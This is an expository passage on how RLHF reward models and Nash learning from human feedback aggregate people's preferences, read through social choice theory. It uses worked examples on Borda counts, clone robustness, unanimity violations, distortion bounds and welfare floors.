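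1. Take one pair, y and z, and write d for r(y) − r(z) and p for p(y ≻ z). The pair adds −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d) to the loss. As r(y) rises, this changes at the rate σ(d) − p, the predicted share of wins minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) cannot reduce the loss, so these rates add up to zero over all of y's opponents. This gives the first-order condition: Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y ≻ z), where both sums run over every z other than y.
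3. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of people.
4. Add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if y also met itself. The left-hand side is now the same increasing function of the score for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

The table below shows the results for Ann, Ben and Cal. The last two columns apply if the chatbot was equally likely to give each response before training.

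| Response | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Probability after training, s = 1 | Probability after training, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6/9 | 0.53 | 39% | 83% |
| B | 5/9 | 0.17 | 28% | 14% |
| A | 4/9 | −0.17 | 19% | 2% |
| D | 3/9 | −0.53 | 14% | under 1% |

Two of the three people prefer B to C, but the fitted scores predict that C will be chosen over B 59 per cent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce the majority cycle among A, B and C, so any fit must get at least one pair wrong. Stronger training then increases C's modest lead to near-certainty.

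The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. A developer may want this for a question about religion, but it can also make a chatbot bland.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore change which response wins. Here, B and C win two contests each and A and D win one each, so B and C now tie. C loses its lead because its unanimous win over D now counts the same as a two-to-one win.

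### Near-duplicate responses

D resembles a copy of C, since all three people rank it immediately below C. The other three responses tie without D, and adding D puts C first. But a copy does not always help the original. If people could not tell C and D apart and tossed a coin to choose between them, each would win half of the comparisons between the two. B would then lead with a score of 5/9, because it beats both C and D by two votes to one.

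Near-duplicate options are a bigger problem in training chatbots than in elections. A developer usually samples the responses from a language model, which may phrase one answer in ten ways and another in only two. The fitted scores then depend partly on how many versions of each answer the sample contains.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing response hardly changes the scores, and shows that standard fitting fails this test. The paper's fix, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, so responses in a crowded region count for less. If people cannot tell C and D apart and each has half the normal weight, the three-way tie between A, B and C returns.

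The repair does not restore the tie if everyone prefers C to D, however similar the two are. Its guarantee assumes that people's choices change gradually as responses change, so that people divide almost evenly between near-copies. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" have nearly the same wording but should not count as duplicates.

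### When a reward model overrules everyone

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the responses instead of giving each response its own independent score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can violate unanimity, even when a model of the same form could represent each person's ranking perfectly.

For example, a reward model might score responses only on detail and caution, using the formula w₁ × detail + w₂ × caution. Ann and Ben always prefer the more detailed response, and Cal always prefers the more cautious one.

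| Response | Detail | Caution | Ann's and Ben's rank | Cal's rank | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Q | 2 | 30 | 2 | 3 | −0.59 |
| R | 1 | 41 | 3 | 1 | −0.81 |
| S | 0 | 40 | 4 | 2 | −0.79 |

Everyone prefers R to S, since R is more detailed and more cautious. But the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss are about 0.001 for detail and −0.020 for caution, so S gets the higher score. The less cautious response wins five of the six comparisons by two votes to one, which pushes the weight on caution below zero. Detail predicts the votes less well, because Q is barely more detailed than R and S but beats them by the same margin as P does. The unanimous vote for R over S favours caution, but the two responses are so similar that this vote has little influence on the weights.

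Ge and colleagues proved that the problem affects every standard convex loss, not just the one based on the Bradley-Terry formula. Rules based on these losses can also fail to follow the majority, even when majority votes produce a ranking without cycles and the reward model could represent that ranking. In the example, the majority ranking is P, Q, R, S, and a model that scored only detail would match it.

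One proposed rule considers only rankings that the reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these, it chooses the ranking that places the responses with the most majority wins as high as possible. The rule satisfies both conditions, but it requires developers to replace the loss function with a voting procedure.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, looked for fixes that keep the usual training. A more flexible reward model does not always help, because they proved that violations can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width. They suspect the same of larger networks but have not proved it.

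Changing the data is more promising. A linear reward model respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and cover every direction evenly. In the example, P and S are more than 30 times as far apart as R and S. If we scale all the differences to the same length before fitting, the model scores R above S. Scaling doesn't work for every data set, because the guarantee also requires even coverage, which may mean collecting more comparisons. Even coverage isn't enough if the lengths vary.

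The model can still depart from the majority ranking under these ideal conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If 51 per cent of people want one thing and 49 per cent want another, a model that always followed the majority would switch completely when a few people changed their minds, so a developer may prefer a compromise.

These proofs show that violations are possible, but not that they are common. Unanimity is also rare among thousands of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that violations matter more when a few written principles replace the annotators. If the principles are helpfulness and harmlessness, a violation means that a response scores higher than another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

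Developers can also add a penalty to the loss whenever the model breaks a condition such as unanimity. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such soft constraints can fail without anyone noticing, so a developer would still need to test the trained model on pairs where everyone prefers the same option.

### What comparisons leave out

A reward model can fit people's choices perfectly and still rank a response with low total welfare above the alternatives, because a choice between two responses reveals little about how much the person cares which one they get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much welfare can be lost this way in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

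In one model of preference data, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and picks y over z with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(z))). Here σ is the logistic function, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If β is 5, someone with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the response they prefer 99 per cent of the time, while someone with utilities of 0.1 and 0 does so 62 per cent of the time. The first person's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the probability only about four times as far from 50 per cent.

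Suppose 20 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from y and nothing from z, while the rest get 0.1 from z and nothing from y. About half of all choices favour y, although its average utility is 0.2 and z's is 0.08. If the list contains one response like y and 99 like z, every comparison divides people about evenly, so a developer with unlimited data still cannot tell which response is y. Choosing a response at random would give an average utility of about 0.08, which is 40 per cent of y's.

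The distortion of a training method is the largest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison and the list of responses is long enough, no method can guarantee a distortion below

h(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, the limit is 2.53. If each person makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to every method that rarely picks a response that would lose a majority vote against each of the others.

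With unlimited data, the guarantees for the two main methods are as follows.

| Method | Free to move the chatbot any distance | Limited in how far it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | h(β) | h(β) |
| RLHF | Worse than h(β), and at least about β when β is large, but never worse than h(β)² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The limit makes RLHF worse when the comparisons involve responses that the chatbot cannot learn to produce. Suppose β is 5 and 97 per cent of people have utilities of 0.2 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z. The other 3 per cent have utilities of 1 for Y and 0 for X and Z. Almost every comparison includes Z, but training can hardly raise the chatbot's tiny chance of producing it. Y beats Z in 3.6 per cent of their comparisons, and X beats Z in 3.2 per cent. Y therefore gets a higher score than X, and RLHF trains the chatbot to give Y, although Y's average utility is 0.03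 and X's is 0.19. In a similar example with β at 10, the result is about 500 times worse than the best available response. If the developer also pairs responses in an unfavourable way, there is no bound on how much worse the result can be.

These figures are worst cases, so they do not predict how well an ordinary chatbot serves its users. They also depend on utilities being comparable between people and on everyone having the same β. The theory gives no way to distinguish somebody who chooses carelessly from somebody with weak preferences.

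The same problem affects public rankings of chatbots. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' choices between anonymous models, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues show that the ranking can depend heavily on which models are compared with each other.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one. Two versions of the chatbot each produce a response, and a preference model predicts how often people would pick one over the other. The goal is a version that no other version beats more than half the time. For a fixed list of responses, this is an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each response a probability.

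In the running example, Nash learning gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero, whereas RLHF picks one winner from the cycle. This lottery wins half of its comparisons against each of A, B and C and two thirds against D, so nothing beats it. Removing D doesn't change the lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that some near-copies can still affect a maximal lottery.

The proof of its guarantee is short. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

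1. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv). This holds because the curve σ(βt) is steepest at t = 0, where its slope is β/4, and its average slope between 0 and 1 is βℓ.
2. Let N be the average utility of the Nash policy and M that of the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one. Averaging the inequality over people and responses gives 0 ≤ β(N/4 − ℓM).
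3. Therefore M/N ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which equals h(β).

The argument still works if both policies must stay close to the chatbot's earlier behaviour. RLHF has no such guarantee because its scores may depend on comparisons with responses the chatbot never gives.

This guarantee covers average utility and does not protect minorities. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response to every alternative, Nash learning with no limit on how far it can move the model trains it to give that response every time.

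### Where Arrow's theorem applies

An unrestricted reward model produces a complete ranking for every profile, so it is a social welfare function in Arrow's sense. It respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. D's effect on C's lead is an example. With a limited reward model, some profiles may be impossible, so the theorem does not apply directly. But Ge and colleagues showed that such a model can violate even unanimity.

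A chatbot, however, needs only a policy, which assigns a probability to each response it could give. Nash learning produces a policy without ranking the responses, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. If A became unavailable, B would beat both C and D and get a probability of 1. If D became unavailable, A, B and C would still get a third each. In Gibbard's terms, the choice is independent of unavailable responses, but it does not come from a fixed ranking. Giving up a ranking is reasonable for a developer who just wants good responses, but less suitable for someone who also wants scores to compare chatbots or filter data.

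Misreporting remains a problem even without the ranking. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences, a random rule that follows unanimous preferences and never rewards lying must pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nash learning does not do this, so an annotator can sometimes gain by lying.

### Protecting people who lose

A developer who cares about how benefits are shared, as well as about the average, needs more than one comparison from each person. If choices split evenly between two responses, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may have strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some conditions on how preferences are structured. For example, if each person answered the same question twice, indifferent people would contradict themselves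 half the time, while people with strong preferences would almost always repeat their answer.

A developer who has estimated each person's preferences separately still has to combine them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, do this in what they call impact space. They describe a choice between two options by a list α of the differences in their features, and person n's preferences by a list θₙ of weights on those features. The person's gain from getting the first option instead of the second is θₙ · α, the sum of the differences after each is multiplied by its weight. A model's impact is the average of (q − ½) × α over all the choices it will face, where q is the probability that it picks the first option in each choice.

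Person n's welfare is then θₙ · impact, measured from a starting point where the model tosses a coin for every choice. Total welfare is a linear function of the impact, and the achievable impacts form a convex set, so finding the best model is a standard optimisation problem. Requiring a minimum level of welfare for each person adds one linear constraint per person.

Suppose a model chooses only between A and C, and picks A with probability q. Ann gains 9 if the model picks A instead of C, while Ben loses 3 and Cal loses 2.

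| Objective | q | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Highest total if nobody may lose more than 1 | 5/6 | 3 | −1 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Highest welfare for the worst-off | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-off rule selects a coin toss, because any other choice makes someone worse off than a coin toss would. With the original utilities, the same rule selects C, which gives everyone at least 3. The results differ because comparisons between responses reveal only differences in each person's utility, so they cannot show that Ben is badly off under A. In this setting, "worst-off" therefore means the person whose wishes the model satisfies least, who may be rich and healthy.

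Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several objectives on people's choices in four data sets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations to charities, trolley problems and responses from language models. In the language-model data, which had 2,387 annotators, both maximising total welfare and RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a welfare floor prevented losses below that level, but protecting a small number of people this way reduced average welfare. People disagreed about which option was better in the trolley and language-model data, while in the kidney and food data they differed mostly in how strongly they felt.

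They also proved that, under their assumptions, RLHF gives everyone the same welfare as a model that picks an annotator at random for each question and follows that person's choice. This rule can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. A closely related rule, which always lets a randomly chosen person decide, lost only a limited share in the four data sets because none of them contained such a group.

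The method cannot protect an interest that none of the chosen features captures. It also infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a careful annotator will appear to have stronger preferences than a hasty one and will count for more in the total.

### Different responses for different people

When a response affects only the user who receives it, the developer can avoid some conflicts by giving people different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example. Half the users get a utility of 1 from the first of two responses and 0 from the second, and the other half have the opposite utilities. Any single policy has an average utility of one half, but a policy that can tell the two groups apart can raise the average to 1 by giving each its preferred response.

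Training a separate policy for each group works only if the groups do not overlap. A Spanish-speaking doctor over 65 may belong to three groups but can receive only one response. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would require up to 1,024 policies for ten groups, with very little data for many of them. Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning so that a single policy does well for every group on a list. Within each group, no fixed policy beats it by much on average. With enough data, its distortion in each group is at most h(β), measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but a very small group requires many more comparisons.

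If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, this guarantee is no better than before. It improves when members want similar things, and the distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favourite response that the chatbot is allowed to give. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. That group got about 93 per cent of the welfare its best single policy would have provided, up from 78 per cent with Nash learning. The ratings came from real people, but the experiment simulated one comparison per person from them and did not test the method on a chatbot's users.

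This approach requires less equality than the worst-off rule. It compares each group's welfare with the highest welfare a single policy could give that group, so a group whose members disagree with one another may still end up with low welfare. The developer also has to choose the groups before training, and a group left out has no guarantee of its own.
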